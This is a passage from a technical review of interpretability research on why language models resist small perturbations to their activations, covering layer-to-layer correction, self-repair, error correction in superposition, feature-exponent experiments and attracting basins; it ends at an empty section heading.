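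Chance therefore does not explain the opposition, but both layers read nearly the same residual stream and could respond to it in opposite ways without the second reacting to the first. To test for a direct reaction, Patrawala and colleagues added αa to the second layer's input, where a is the first layer's contribution. As they increased α from −1 to 1, the second layer's contribution opposed a more strongly, in a nearly linear relationship. When they removed a completely (α = −1), the cosine between the two contributions became positive in some layers, so those layers partly replaced what was missing. When they amplified a to several times its normal size, the correction weakened.

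### Could this mechanism cancel a random push?

The scaling test does not settle this question, because it only changes activations along the vector that the previous layer just added. A random change in 4,096 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to that vector, so a layer could cancel part of the previous layer's contribution without affecting the random change.

Patrawala and colleagues also examined which directions a layer corrects. They averaged the layer's Jacobian J with its transpose, which gives a matrix with 4,096 perpendicular directions, called eigenvectors, each with a number λ, its eigenvalue. After passing through the layer, a small push along one of these directions has about 1 + λ times its original strength in that direction. The layer cancels the push if λ is −1 and strengthens it by half if λ is 0.5.

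They looked up the eigenvalues for the 50 directions that explained the most variance in the previous layer's contribution, a little over 15% in total. For pairs of layers without a correction, these eigenvalues clustered around 0. For pairs with one, they clustered around −1 and around 0.5, so the next layer removes some parts of the contribution and strengthens others rather than weakening all of it evenly.

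About 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues were negative, but this count alone does not show that the layer also shrinks most random pushes. A random push has about the same squared component along every eigenvector, so the share the layer cancels depends on the average eigenvalue. Suppose 3,000 eigenvalues were −0.1 and the rest 0.1. The average would be −0.046, and one layer would cancel less than 5% of a random push. If 20 layers each did the same to what was left, 39% of the push would remain along its original direction. However, each layer can also turn part of the push into a new deviation at right angles to it, so the total deviation need not shrink. Repeated weak cancellation could still contribute to robustness, but these experiments do not measure whether it does.

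The correction may have a purpose unrelated to noise. It occurred most often at numbers, dates and punctuation marks, and more often later in a text, where more context is available. Patrawala and colleagues propose, but did not test, that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context. For the token "202" in "1,808,202", the candidates might include "hundred", "thousand" and "million".

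Two findings count against a simpler explanation they examined, that blocks add too much and the next layer corrects the excess. This might happen because most blocks receive a rescaled activation, which doesn't preserve the original's length. But the correction also appears in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which normalise the blocks' outputs, and it removes specific parts of a contribution rather than shrinking all of it.

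Stable regions and this correction do not always occur in the same models, as the table shows.

| Model family | Stable regions, according to Janiak and colleagues | Correction between neighbouring layers, according to Patrawala and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | yes | yes |
| Qwen2 | yes | yes |
| Llama | yes | yes |
| GPT-2 | yes | no |
| Phi | yes | no |
| Gemma | no | yes |

GPT-2 and Phi are the more important cases because they have stable regions without the correction, so the correction cannot be necessary for stable regions. The Gemma row is less certain because of the later measurements in Gemma-2-9B. The two groups also did not always study the same model within a family.

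Both phenomena, however, develop during pretraining. In OLMo 7B, the correction was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear after 21%. MLP blocks also do most of the correcting. Each MLP block tends to oppose the MLP and attention blocks just before it, while attention blocks tend to reinforce one another. In GPT-2, the MLP blocks may produce plateaus without opposing the layer immediately before them.

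### Losing a layer and receiving noise

Language models can also work without some of their parts, which researchers often mention alongside the models' resistance to noise. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models or swapped two neighbouring ones, without retraining. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy in predicting the next token. But deleting or swapping the first layer was disastrous in every model, and changing the last layers did more damage than changing the middle ones. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one.

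These figures describe single tokens. If a model keeps 95% of its top predictions and the changes are independent, the chance that 20 consecutive predictions stay the same is 36%. If it keeps 72%, the chance is about 0.1%. By this measure, deleting a layer can alter the text a great deal.

Deleting a layer subtracts its contribution from the residual stream, which shifts the activations in one particular direction. Unlike a random shift, this removes something useful without adding anything unrelated. Lad and colleagues suggest that models still work after the deletion because several paths through the network support the same prediction. This redundancy doesn't explain why a random vector has little effect when it reaches every later layer.

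The length of this push is also a poor guide to the damage. *No Free Swap* (2026) found that methods that measure the effect on a model's output agreed on which layers were safe to remove, while methods based on how much a layer changes the activations often picked the wrong ones.

When part of a model is removed, the remaining parts sometimes change their behaviour to compensate, which researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed the output of one attention layer and found that another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, so the models had not learned to compensate by having parts randomly disabled during training. They also found that late MLP layers reduce the probability of the most probable token. These layers could compensate for a loss without any part of the model detecting it, because they would suppress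 the token less when an earlier layer promotes it less.

Normalisation can have a similar effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* traced part of the compensation to the last LayerNorm.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of an attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention block, in the last layer of Pythia-160M. No attention or MLP block comes after this head, so only the normalisation step, LayerNorm, can compensate when an experimenter removes the head's output. If the removal reduces the activation's length from 10 to 9, LayerNorm scales up everything left by 11%, including the other evidence for the correct token. In other cases, later heads and MLP blocks also contribute, but the amount of self-repair varies so much between tokens that it is hard to summarise in one number.

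Random noise usually lengthens an activation instead. LayerNorm, which helps a model recover from a missing head, then weakens the original signal by scaling the activation down, as in the earlier example where the noise was as long as the activation.

### The experiment that would settle the mechanism

Shinkle and Heimersheim moved activations toward those of another prompt, and Patrawala and colleagues rescaled a layer's existing output. Neither study added a random push, so it is still an assumption that the MLP blocks that produce the plateaus between prompts also protect a model from random pushes.

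A direct test would add a random vector to the activations in an early layer. After every later layer, it would measure the remaining deviation from the unperturbed activations and the distance between the activations of two unrelated prompts. If the deviation becomes shorter than the added vector, the layers are removing it. If it keeps its length while the prompts' activations move apart, it is shrinking only relative to the distance between prompts. Repeating the test with the MLP blocks frozen would show whether those blocks are responsible.

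## Six models tested for error correction that favours feature directions

Superposition would make it useful for later layers to remove small deviations from an activation. A model in superposition computes with more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another in every layer. To get correct results, the model has to filter out small readings of many features but still respond to a large reading of one. Such a model would resist random pushes, which change many readings slightly, and respond to pushes along a single feature.

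### Why interference can grow from layer to layer

A cleverer arrangement of the features would hardly reduce the interference. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give a lower bound for F features in d dimensions. If a linear read-off gives each feature a reading of 1 when only that feature is present, the average squared reading that one feature causes in another is at least

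(F − d) / (d(F − 1))

For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the square root of this bound is about 1/64, the same as the typical overlap between random directions. In seven tests with random directions, the average interference was within 0.05% of the bound, so training could not lower it much further.

Overlaps add up when many features are active. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) estimate the interference in a single reading at about √(k/d) for k active features in d dimensions. In the earlier example with 50 active features, the interference is 11% of an active feature's strength.

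Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, asked whether a network can still compute with such readings. Their basic task is to find out, for every pair of features, whether both are present. The obvious network has one neuron per pair, which computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and this is 1 if both features are 1 and 0 otherwise. For 1,000 features, that takes 499,500 neurons.

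A much smaller network connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and also subtracts 1, so a neuron responds only if at least two features in its subset are present. To check whether a particular pair is present, we average the outputs of the neurons whose subsets contain both features. Other features sometimes activate some of these neurons, but if few features are present at once, the average stays close to the right answer. This works even if the input features are in superposition.

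Hänni and colleagues also proved that wide networks with random weights approximately represent these pairs. A researcher may therefore be able to read a combination of features from a model's activations even if the model never uses it.

Stacking such layers is harder because the errors in one layer's readings enter the next layer's computation and, in a simple stack, could grow exponentially. If the error doubled in each layer, an initial error of 0.02 would reach 0.64 after five layers, and an absent feature could look present.

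### A threshold that blocks many weak readings

To stop this growth, Hänni and colleagues insert an error-correcting layer after each computing layer. It uses the function

round(x) = 3 · ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3 · ReLU(x − 2/3)

which is 0 for readings up to 1/3 and 1 for readings of 2/3 or more, with a straight line in between.

Suppose a later neuron adds up the readings of eleven features. One feature is present and reads 0.9. The other ten are absent but read 0.1 each because of interference. The sum is 1.9, although only one feature is present. If the network rounds the readings first, the sum is 1.

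Suppose the eleven features lie at right angles to one another and a push raises every reading by 0.1. The push has a length of 0.1 × √11, or about 0.33. The readings become 1.0 and 0.2, which the threshold still turns into 1 and 0, so the push has no effect. A push of the same length along one absent feature raises that feature's reading from 0.1 to 0.43, which the threshold turns into about 0.3. The threshold blocks the push spread across all the features but lets through part of the push along one feature. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call this property feature-specific error correction.

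The construction by Hänni and colleagues rounds the inputs of neurons rather than the readings of single features, which limits how many features it can handle. Suppose there are m features, of which only a handful are active at once. Each neuron receives about m/√d features with random signs, and each reading has an error of about 1/√d. The errors partly cancel, and their sum is about

√(m/√d) × 1/√d = m^(1/2) / d^(3/4)

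Rounding removes this error only if the error is below 1/3, so m can be at most about d^1.5. In 4,096 dimensions, that is about 260,000 features, although the estimate ignores constant and logarithmic factors that could change it considerably.

The main theorem gives the same limit, but starts with the number of features and finds a width that is sufficient. A network with 2L layers and a width of about m^(2/3) · s², again ignoring logarithmic factors, can carry out any L-step computation on m features for nearly all inputs that keep at most s features active at each step.

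Adler and Shavit proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that, for a broad class of problems, computing m features takes at least about √(m · log m) neurons. For these problems, a network with d neurons therefore can't compute many more than d² features.

The requirements are strict even for one layer. Li and colleagues calculated how many dimensions a layer of thresholds needs to check every pair of features correctly when the features point in random directions. For 50 active features out of a million, the formulas give about 9,300 to 14,200 dimensions, depending on how the layer sets its thresholds and how strictly we count errors. With 4,096 dimensions, the most lenient formula gives a limit of about 24 active features. The formulas are exact only in the limit of very large numbers, and a language model presumably doesn't need to check every pair.

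These theorems show that error correction makes long computations in superposition possible, but not that every such computation needs it or that language models compute this way. They also assume that each feature is either present or absent, and that few are present at once.

Hänni and colleagues call the plateaus in GPT-2 only "weak evidence" for error correction. A plateau around an activation doesn't show whether the later layers treat feature directions differently from other directions, so an experiment has to compare the two kinds of direction.

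### Rotating an activation toward two directions at once

In June 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim published a comparison between activation changes along one feature direction and changes of equal length split between two. They reasoned that if each feature has its own threshold, the split change should have less effect.

They rotate an activation a toward a mixture of two directions. First they adjust the directions so that they are at right angles to a and to each other, and give them length 1. If u₁ and u₂ are the adjusted directions, the rotated activation is

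a(α, φ) = cos α · a + sin α · ‖a‖ · (cos φ · u₁ + sin φ · u₂)

The angle α is how far the activation turns. The angle φ sets the mixture of u₁ and u₂, which is all u₁ at 0 degrees, equal parts of both at 45 degrees and all u₂ at 90 degrees.

In the main experiments, they altered the last token's activation at layer 2 in five-token web texts and measured the L2 distance at the second-to-last layer. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest α at which the median distance over 30 texts exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, they recorded the largest response along each direction alone and set the threshold at half the smaller one. The name is slightly misleading, because the response at this angle is already well above the flat part of the curve.

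One pair of directions in Gemma-2-9B represented wealth and gender. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim steered the model with a mixture of the two to check that the combination made sense. The model continued "The other day I met someone who" with a description of a homeless woman.

### The exponent p

Let v₁, v₂ and so on be the projections of a push onto the feature directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim assume that the response has the form

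R = F(w₁|v₁|^p + w₂|v₂|^p + …)

where the weights w₁, w₂ and so on give the model's sensitivity to each feature, and F turns the sum into a response. If the other features contribute little, the plateau-breaking angles for mixtures of two directions satisfy

(sin α · cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α · sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

Here α₁ and α₂ are the plateau-breaking angles for each direction on its own. The equation describes a superellipse, which in suitably scaled coordinates is a circle at p = 2 and approaches a square as p increases. For wealth and gender, the best fit was p = 2.40, and the measured points lay 1.2% from the curve on average.

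Whether the model has a plateau depends on F rather than on p. If F is flat at first and then rises steeply, the model has a plateau even at p = 2, where it responds to feature directions as it does to any others. The model can therefore be robust to random pushes at any value of p.

### Why p = 2 cannot favour every feature

If a push of length 1 goes along one of two features, each with a weight of 1, the sum inside F is 1 whatever p is. If the push is an even mixture of the two, its projection onto each feature is 1/√2. At p = 2, each feature then adds 1/2, so the sum is again 1 and the mixture is as effective as a push along either feature. At p = 4, each adds 1/4, so the sum is 1/2.

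Unequal weights don't help at p = 2. With weights of 9 and 1, an even mixture of the two features gives a sum of 5, so the model is more sensitive to the mixture than to the weaker feature.

With more features than dimensions, the limitation is more severe. At p = 2, the sum can be written as

w₁v₁² + w₂v₂² + … = vᵀAv

where A is a d × d matrix. As with a linear response, the sensitivities along d perpendicular axes determine the sensitivity in every other direction. A random direction has, on average, the mean of these d values. If the features point evenly in all directions, their average sensitivity is the same mean, however many features there are. The model can't then be more sensitive to features in general than to random directions. It could favour one part of the space, but it would also favour the mixtures in that part.

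An exponent p above 2 removes this limit, but it doesn't prove superposition. A network with thousands of dimensions and only 100 features, all at right angles, would also have p > 2 if each feature had its own threshold.

### Exponents for six types of direction

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim made 33 contrastive directions: 14 for concepts such as tense, sentiment and honesty, 10 for natural languages and 9 for programming languages. They used only the 318 pairs with an absolute cosine similarity below 0.1, because making strongly overlapping directions perpendicular changes them so much that their labels may no longer apply.

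They also tested two other sets of candidate features. One was the 33 SAE directions most active in a sample of 10,000 texts. The other came from MELBO, a method that searches for the directions that most affect later activations, without using labelled prompts.

The other three types were controls. PCA directions are those along which activations vary most. Random directions are drawn uniformly from all directions, and random-difference directions are averages of differences between randomly paired activations.

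The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B. The last column is calculated from the median p, as explained below.

| Direction | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p | Extra push needed for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) | 2.30 | 5% |
| SAE | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) | 2.19 | 3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) | 2.16 | 3% |
| PCA | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) | 1.97 | −0.5% |
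| Random difference | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) | 2.02 | 0.3% |

The evidence is strongest for contrastive directions, whose interval lies well above those of all the controls. The interval for MELBO begins at 2.01 and overlaps those of the controls.

The result for contrastive directions also held in five other models: Llama-3.1-8B, Yi-1.5-9B, Qwen3-1.7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then varied the layers, the token, the text source and the threshold. They also added vectors instead of rotating, and measured cosine distance or KL divergence instead of L2 distance. In every variation, the mean p for contrastive directions was between 2.24 and 2.63.

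Two of the controls test less than they appear to. An even mixture of two isotropic random directions is also an isotropic random direction, so in any model it should, on average, break the plateau at about the same angle as a single one. Random-difference directions behave similarly because each is an average of 30 differences, which makes it roughly normally distributed, and a mixture of two such averages has roughly the same distribution. These controls show that the fitting method doesn't produce p > 2 by itself, but they could hardly have given a very different result.

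PCA directions are a better test because a mixture of two principal directions is usually not a principal direction. Their exponent could have differed from 2, but it did not clearly differ. However, high variance is only one way a direction can be special without being a feature.

### How much further a mixture must be pushed

To see what an exponent of 2.3 means in practice, take two directions that both break the plateau at the angle α₁. For an even mixture, cos φ and sin φ are both 1/√2, and the equation becomes

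2 · (sin α / (√2 · sin α₁))^p = 1

Solving for the ratio of the sines gives

sin α / sin α₁ = 2^(1/2 − 1/p)

The sine of the angle measures how far the activation moves sideways. The ratio of the sine at which an even mixture breaks the plateau to the sine at which each direction alone does is 1 at p = 2, 1.05 at p = 2.3 and 1.41 at infinite p. If each direction alone breaks the plateau at 30 degrees, an even mixture breaks it at 31.5 degrees when p is 2.3. When p is infinite, each feature has a separate threshold, and the mixture would have to reach 45 degrees.

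An effect of 5% is small compared with the differences between individual directions. Sensitivity, measured by KL divergence, varied between directions by a factor of up to about 70. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small push, so this would correspond to a factor of about 8 in the push's length. The exponent doesn't reflect these differences, because the formula divides by each direction's own plateau-breaking angle. A model with p = 2 could therefore have them too, and most of the contrast between an effective steering direction and a random one may have nothing to do with feature-specific error correction.

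The exponent p matters more when a push affects more than two features. For a push divided evenly among n perpendicular features with equal weights, the ratio is n^(1/2 − 1/p). With 4,096 features, it is 1.7 at p = 2.3, 4 at p = 3 and 64 for infinite p. This assumes that the exponent measured on pairs also applies to larger mixtures, which the experiments did not test.

The assumption that all other features contribute little also becomes doubtful if there are far more features than dimensions. With a million randomly oriented, equally weighted features in 4,096 dimensions, a push along one feature overlaps slightly with all the others. At p = 4, these overlaps together add 18% as much to the sum as the chosen feature does. At p = 2.3, they add about 79 times as much, so the chosen feature would barely stand out.

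An exponent of 2.3 is therefore hard to reconcile with a million equally important features. The response may depend on far fewer features, or the features may have very unequal weights. The true exponent may also be higher, with the many small contributions pulling the measured value toward 2.

### Moving away from the candidate features

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim give another reason the true exponent could be higher. Contrastive directions only approximate a model's features, and an error in the direction should bring the measured exponent p closer to 2.

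To test this in Gemma-2-9B, they gradually rotated each direction in 40 pairs of contrastive directions toward a random one. The median p fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.0. The final value was expected, since random directions give p ≈ 2, but the steady fall suggests that contrastive directions are closer to something the model favours than nearby directions are.

No one knows the true features of a language model, so the researchers repeated the test in a toy model with known features. Dmitry Vaintrob had described this network in *A tale of three theories* (2026). The network's task is to remove noise from a long list of numbers in which two entries are 1 and the rest are 0. Each entry is one feature. The network has 1,024 neurons for 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 features, so it has to process them in superposition.

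With 8,192 features, the noise has a length of about 16, compared with 1.4 for the clean signal. But it changes each entry by only about 0.17 on average, so a threshold can separate it from the two entries that are 1.

The network multiplies its input by a random matrix of 0s, 1s and −1s and scales the result. It then applies tanh³ to each number and multiplies by the transposed matrix, which gives a list of the same length as the input. The tanh³ function is a soft threshold that turns 0.1 into 0.001 but 1 into 0.44. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim chose how many of the matrix's entries were zero and fitted two scaling factors, but did not train the matrix.

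With the true feature directions, p was between 3 and 3.4 and was highest in the network with the most features per neuron. In one example with 8,192 features, the plateau ended at push lengths of about 4.1 and 4.3 along two feature directions. It ended at 4.7 along an even mixture of the two, and at 5.9 along random directions.

When the cosine between the tested directions and the true features was only about 0.8, p fell to between 2.3 and 2.6, so the values in language models could come from true features with a much higher exponent. But Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did not rely much on the exact numbers, because the toy model has only two layers, an unusual threshold function and features that are simply on or off. The toy model mainly shows that the method can detect error correction in a model built to have it.

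### Other reasons for an exponent above 2

Plateaus may have a cause other than error correction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that training might make models robust more generally, perhaps by creating broad attracting basins. Real activations might also lie on a curved surface in activation space, and later layers might move slightly displaced activations back toward it. This second explanation would not require features with fixed directions.

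They argue that p > 2 would still show that the model treats the candidate directions preferentially. That is a weaker conclusion than feature-specific error correction. A contrastive push moves activations toward those that real texts produce, while a mixture of two unrelated concepts may move them toward activations that real texts produce less often. A model could respond differently to the two pushes for that reason alone.

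If the exponent p measured how closely a direction matches a feature, researchers could find features by searching for directions with a high p. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried this in preliminary experiments, but found directions with a high p that did not otherwise behave like features. They concluded that p > 2 is probably necessary for a direction to be a feature, but not sufficient.

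This also weakens the evidence from MELBO. The method selects directions for their large effect, so they are likely to be at peaks of the model's response. A mixture of two such directions usually has a smaller effect than either one alone, whether or not they correspond to features.

### Do SAE directions receive special treatment?

An earlier, preliminary study had produced a different result for SAE directions. It used Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B, with contrastive directions from English to Mandarin, from Python to Haskell and from male to female. The experimenters took ten prompts from one side, such as English, and rotated their activations toward the other. For comparison, they rotated the same activations toward SAE directions and toward differences between random activations.

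The contrastive directions produced a response at much smaller angles than the others. In Qwen3, rotating toward Mandarin by about 20 degrees made roughly 80% of the output tokens Mandarin. SAE directions mostly behaved like random ones, whether the features were active in the prompt, typical of the other side or chosen at random. The experimenters concluded that models don't treat SAE directions specially and saw this as evidence that SAEs don't find the features a model computes with.

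The earlier study measured how far an activation must be pushed along a single direction to break the plateau. The later exponent of 2.28 for SAE directions measures how much further it must be pushed along a mixture of two directions than along either one alone, so the two results are compatible. For example, two SAE directions could each break the plateau at 30 degrees, as a random direction does, while their mixture breaks it at 31 degrees.

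The broad conclusion of the earlier study is harder to defend, since a slight preference for SAE directions over their mixtures is a form of special treatment. But the median effect is only about 3%, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured it in one model with 33 very active SAE directions. Less active directions might give a different exponent. In Lee and Heimersheim's earlier tests on GPT-2, only some SAE features had a larger effect than an artificial mixture.

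Borobia and colleagues found a different sign that SAE directions reflect something a model has learned. For each of 24 published SAEs, they calculated the least interference that a linear read-off of its directions could achieve. It was always higher than for the same number of random directions. For SAEs fitted to a copy of a model with random weights, the interference was close to that of random directions in all ten layers compared. The extra interference therefore comes from what the model learned rather than from the way SAEs work. This doesn't show that the model's later layers use the SAE directions.

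### Do trained networks compute in superposition at all?

The argument for feature-specific error correction depends on the premise that trained networks compute in superposition. Researchers have found this hard to establish even for a network with 50 neurons.

In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues introduced a toy model that had to apply ReLU to each of 100 inputs using only 50 neurons. Most inputs were zero at any one time. A network without superposition could handle 50 inputs perfectly and ignore the other 50. The toy model had a lower error than such a network would, so it seemed to compute in superposition.

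Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. The model had a residual connection that added a noisy copy of the inputs to the output. This was equivalent to training the 50 neurons on the target

y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M mixes the inputs with one another. The neurons could lower their error by learning part of this mixture, without computing more than 50 ReLU functions.

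When Bhagat and colleagues removed M, the network no longer did better than it would by handling only half of the inputs. Up to a point, a larger M gave a larger advantage. The advantage disappeared at once when they continued training on targets without M, which suggests that M did not merely help the network find a good solution during training.

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained the network without the residual connection, which also removed M, and minimised the average fourth power of the errors (L4 loss) instead of the average square (L2 loss).

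L4 loss averages the fourth power of the errors, so it penalises large errors more heavily than mean squared error does. Suppose one network makes an error of 1 on half of the inputs and none on the rest, while another makes an error of 0.7 on every input. Their mean squared errors are almost the same, at 0.50 and 0.49, but their L4 losses are 0.50 and 0.24. L4 loss therefore favours the network that handles all the inputs moderately well.

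The trained networks followed this pattern. With L2 loss, the network learned half of the inputs and ignored the rest. With L4 loss, it learned all 100 inputs about equally well, and its loss was about 1/28 that of a network handling only half of them. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 gave solutions similar to L4's.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also worked out how the network does this. Each input activates its own combination of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the combinations of 10 to 12 inputs. When they moved the activity caused by one input onto the same number of neurons belonging to another, the network's strongest output always changed to the one for the second input. These combinations resemble the random ones that Hänni and colleagues had proposed.

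The combinations overlap, so they still interfere with each other. The network makes each output about 19% too small, which also shrinks the spurious outputs that interference causes when an input is zero. A threshold would remove those spurious outputs instead of only shrinking them.

The two papers on the toy model agree that L2 loss does not lead to computation in superposition in this task. In a set of 400 small networks, Borobia and colleagues also found that the least possible interference was 19 to 32 times the theoretical minimum after training with L2 loss, but within 0.02% of the minimum after training with L4 loss. Random directions reach the minimum too, so this result shows that the loss changes how a network arranges its features, but not that the L4 networks compute well.

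Small networks can therefore learn to compute in superposition, but whether they do depends on the training objective. Language models are trained to give the correct next token a high probability, not to minimise either of these losses, and the toy results don't show which solution that objective produces.

The 50-neuron network also has only one hidden layer, so there are no later layers where errors could grow. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether deeper networks would develop error-correcting layers like those of Hänni and colleagues.

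## Llama, OLMo and Qwen: activations in attracting basins

A model could also resist random changes to its activations without a threshold for each feature, if its layers moved the changed activations back toward the kind that text produces. In October 2026, Finlayson and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire argued that language models work this way. In their account, the layers distort activation space so that activations collect in attracting basins, from which the model produces coherent text. They compare the model, which needs no separate mechanism to detect and repair errors, to a dead trout that can swim upstream in turbulent water because of its body shape alone.

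### A circle through an activation

Finlayson and colleagues rotate an activation a through a full circle, usually toward a random direction, and keep its norm constant. They send every point a(θ) on the circle through a block of one or more layers, f, and take two readings at each angle θ:

norm growth = ‖f(a(θ))‖ / ‖a‖

speed = ‖d f(a(θ)) / dθ‖

Norm growth is how much longer the activation becomes in the block. Speed is how fast the output moves as the input rotates. The input moves at a speed of ‖a‖, so a block that added the same vector to every input would also have a speed of ‖a‖ and would leave the length of every deviation unchanged. A block with a lower speed shortens small deviations, and one with a higher speed lengthens them.

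Finlayson and colleagues ran these probes on Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They compared natural activations, taken from web pages and other texts, with three artificial kinds. Norm-matched activations have random directions and preserve only the mean and variance of the natural norms. To make shuffled activations, they randomly swapped each coordinate's values among natural activations, which preserves each coordinate's mean and variance but destroys the relationships between coordinates. Gaussian activations, which Heimersheim used in GPT-2, preserve each coordinate's mean and variance as well as the correlations between coordinates.

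In several experiments, the only text kept before the token was a start-of-text marker. Attention could then use only that marker and the token itself, which isolated the effect of the MLP blocks.

### Norm growth around natural and artificial activations

In all three models, norm growth is modest in a broad region around a natural activation and much higher outside it. In several layers, norm growth also has a small peak at the natural activation within this region, so turning the activation slightly in a random direction reduces its growth. Some models don't show the pattern in their earliest and last layers.

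Like natural activations, shuffled and Gaussian activations lie in the broad region, so the right means and variances seem to be enough to put an activation there. But they do not sit on a clear peak. Their norms also grow less than those of natural activations, and in many layers shrink.

Finlayson and colleagues used this difference to classify an activation as natural if its norm growth exceeds a threshold. They measured how well this works with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on the choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen natural activation has greater norm growth than a randomly chosen artificial one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With 128 activations of each kind, an AUROC of 0.983 means that the artificial activation has the greater norm growth in about 280 of the 16,384 possible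 pairs.

The table gives the AUROC for norm growth at each model's best layer, and for a second test that uses barriers between activations.

| Model | Norm growth, Gaussian | Norm growth, shuffled | Barriers, Gaussian | Barriers, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.983 | 1.000 | 0.963 | 0.980 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.984 | 0.996 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.965 | 0.998 | 0.938 | 0.986 |

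Other layers separate the activations less well. For Gaussian activations, the AUROC falls to 0.555 near the end of Llama and to 0.478, no better than guessing, in Qwen's last layer.

The shrinking is surprising because a layer has to write against the activation to shorten it. If a block adds a vector c, then

‖a + c‖² = ‖a‖² + 2a·c + ‖c‖²

If c is 40% as long as a, adding c shrinks the norm only if the cosine between them is below −0.2. For random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of −0.2 is about 13 standard deviations from zero. But Patrawala and colleagues found average cosines of about −0.2 between neighbouring layers' contributions on ordinary text. So a layer whose output partly cancels something in the residual stream is not necessarily responding to an unnatural activation.

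### Barriers between natural activations

Speed distinguishes natural activations from artificial ones when the circle passes through two activations and the block contains several layers, such as layers 16 to 19 in Llama. The speed at a single activation is not enough to tell them apart. Between two natural activations, the speed rises to a peak, which Finlayson and colleagues call a velocity barrier. Two shuffled or Gaussian activations generally lie in one basin with no barrier between them. To check this, they drew 128 new natural pairs and classified pairs by barrier height, which gave the AUROCs of 0.938 to 0.996 in the table.

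The barriers resemble the boundaries Janiak and colleagues found between stable regions. In OLMo, maps of spheres that pass through three natural activations show the basins packed together within one hemisphere.

However, a filter for individual features would produce the same contrast. In the earlier example with 50 active features, a Gaussian imitation gives every feature a reading of about 11% of an active feature's strength. Nearly all of these readings would stay below a threshold at half strength along the whole path between two imitations, so there would be no barrier. On the path between two natural activations at right angles, the second activation's features would rise above the threshold at 30 degrees and the first activation's features would fall below it at 60 degrees, so the output would change quickly at both angles.

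A harder test would use artificial activations with strong features in unnatural combinations, like those Giglemiani and colleagues built from SAE directions for GPT-2.

### What later layers do to artificial activations

Finlayson and colleagues inserted artificial activations at different depths and followed them through the remaining layers. The norm growth of these activations gradually approached that of natural ones. Norm-matched activations grew very fast at first, then slowly, and then at close to the natural rate. In Llama, a norm-matched activation moved into the low-growth region almost immediately, and a shuffled one eventually reached a small peak like those of natural activations. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction spread over many layers.

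For norm-matched activations, there is a simpler explanation. As with the plateaus between two prompts, later layers might add enough output to make the random vector a small share of the activation, without removing any of it. If that output were at right angles to the random vector and tripled the activation's length, it would make up eight ninths of the squared length, and the activation would look more natural.

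This explanation does not work where shuffled and Gaussian activations shrink, because a vector can get shorter only if something cancels part of it. These cases are therefore better evidence that the layers remove something. But we can't tell from the norm whether the layers removed the unnatural part. An activation could also look natural again and still be wrong, as it would be if a random push on an activation for "Paris" left it in the basin for "London".

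### Does slow movement mean attraction?

A low speed does not by itself show that a basin attracts activations, because attraction requires small deviations to shrink as they pass through the block. Finlayson and colleagues focus mainly on how speeds compare between regions. Suppose the speed is 1.2 times ‖a‖ at a natural activation and 4 times ‖a‖ at the barrier. A map of relative speeds would show a basin around the activation, but a small deviation inside it would grow by 20% as it passed through the block.

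*Hallucination Basins* (2026) points out that if every layer pulled all activations together, different inputs would produce the same output. Any attraction must therefore be confined to local regions, with the space between them stretched. The barriers are consistent with this.

The word "attracting" also needs qualification. Strictly, an attractor is a state or set of states that a system approaches when the same rule acts on it repeatedly, but a language model applies each layer once and every layer is different. *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa, 2026) therefore defines a basin only by its result, as a set of states from which the remaining layers produce the same output. *There are walls in language models*, a forum post about Gemma 3 27B, describes separate clusters of activations for different types of response. Pushing an activation from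 one cluster to another changed the behaviour abruptly, but the post concludes that the clusters are "launchpads" for different outputs and not attractors.

Removing the context is another limitation, although the norm-growth curves looked similar when Finlayson and colleagues left it in. Nishikawa and colleagues found that blocking information from other tokens in a GPT-style model generally changed predictions less when the blocking began in a later layer, so the missing context may matter less for probes of later layers. But a probe with no later tokens cannot be used to test whether a disturbance would spread to them, as it did in the tests by Rubin and colleagues. The disturbance may still affect other tokens even if the layers repair the activation where it began.

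### Moving one token into the refusal basin

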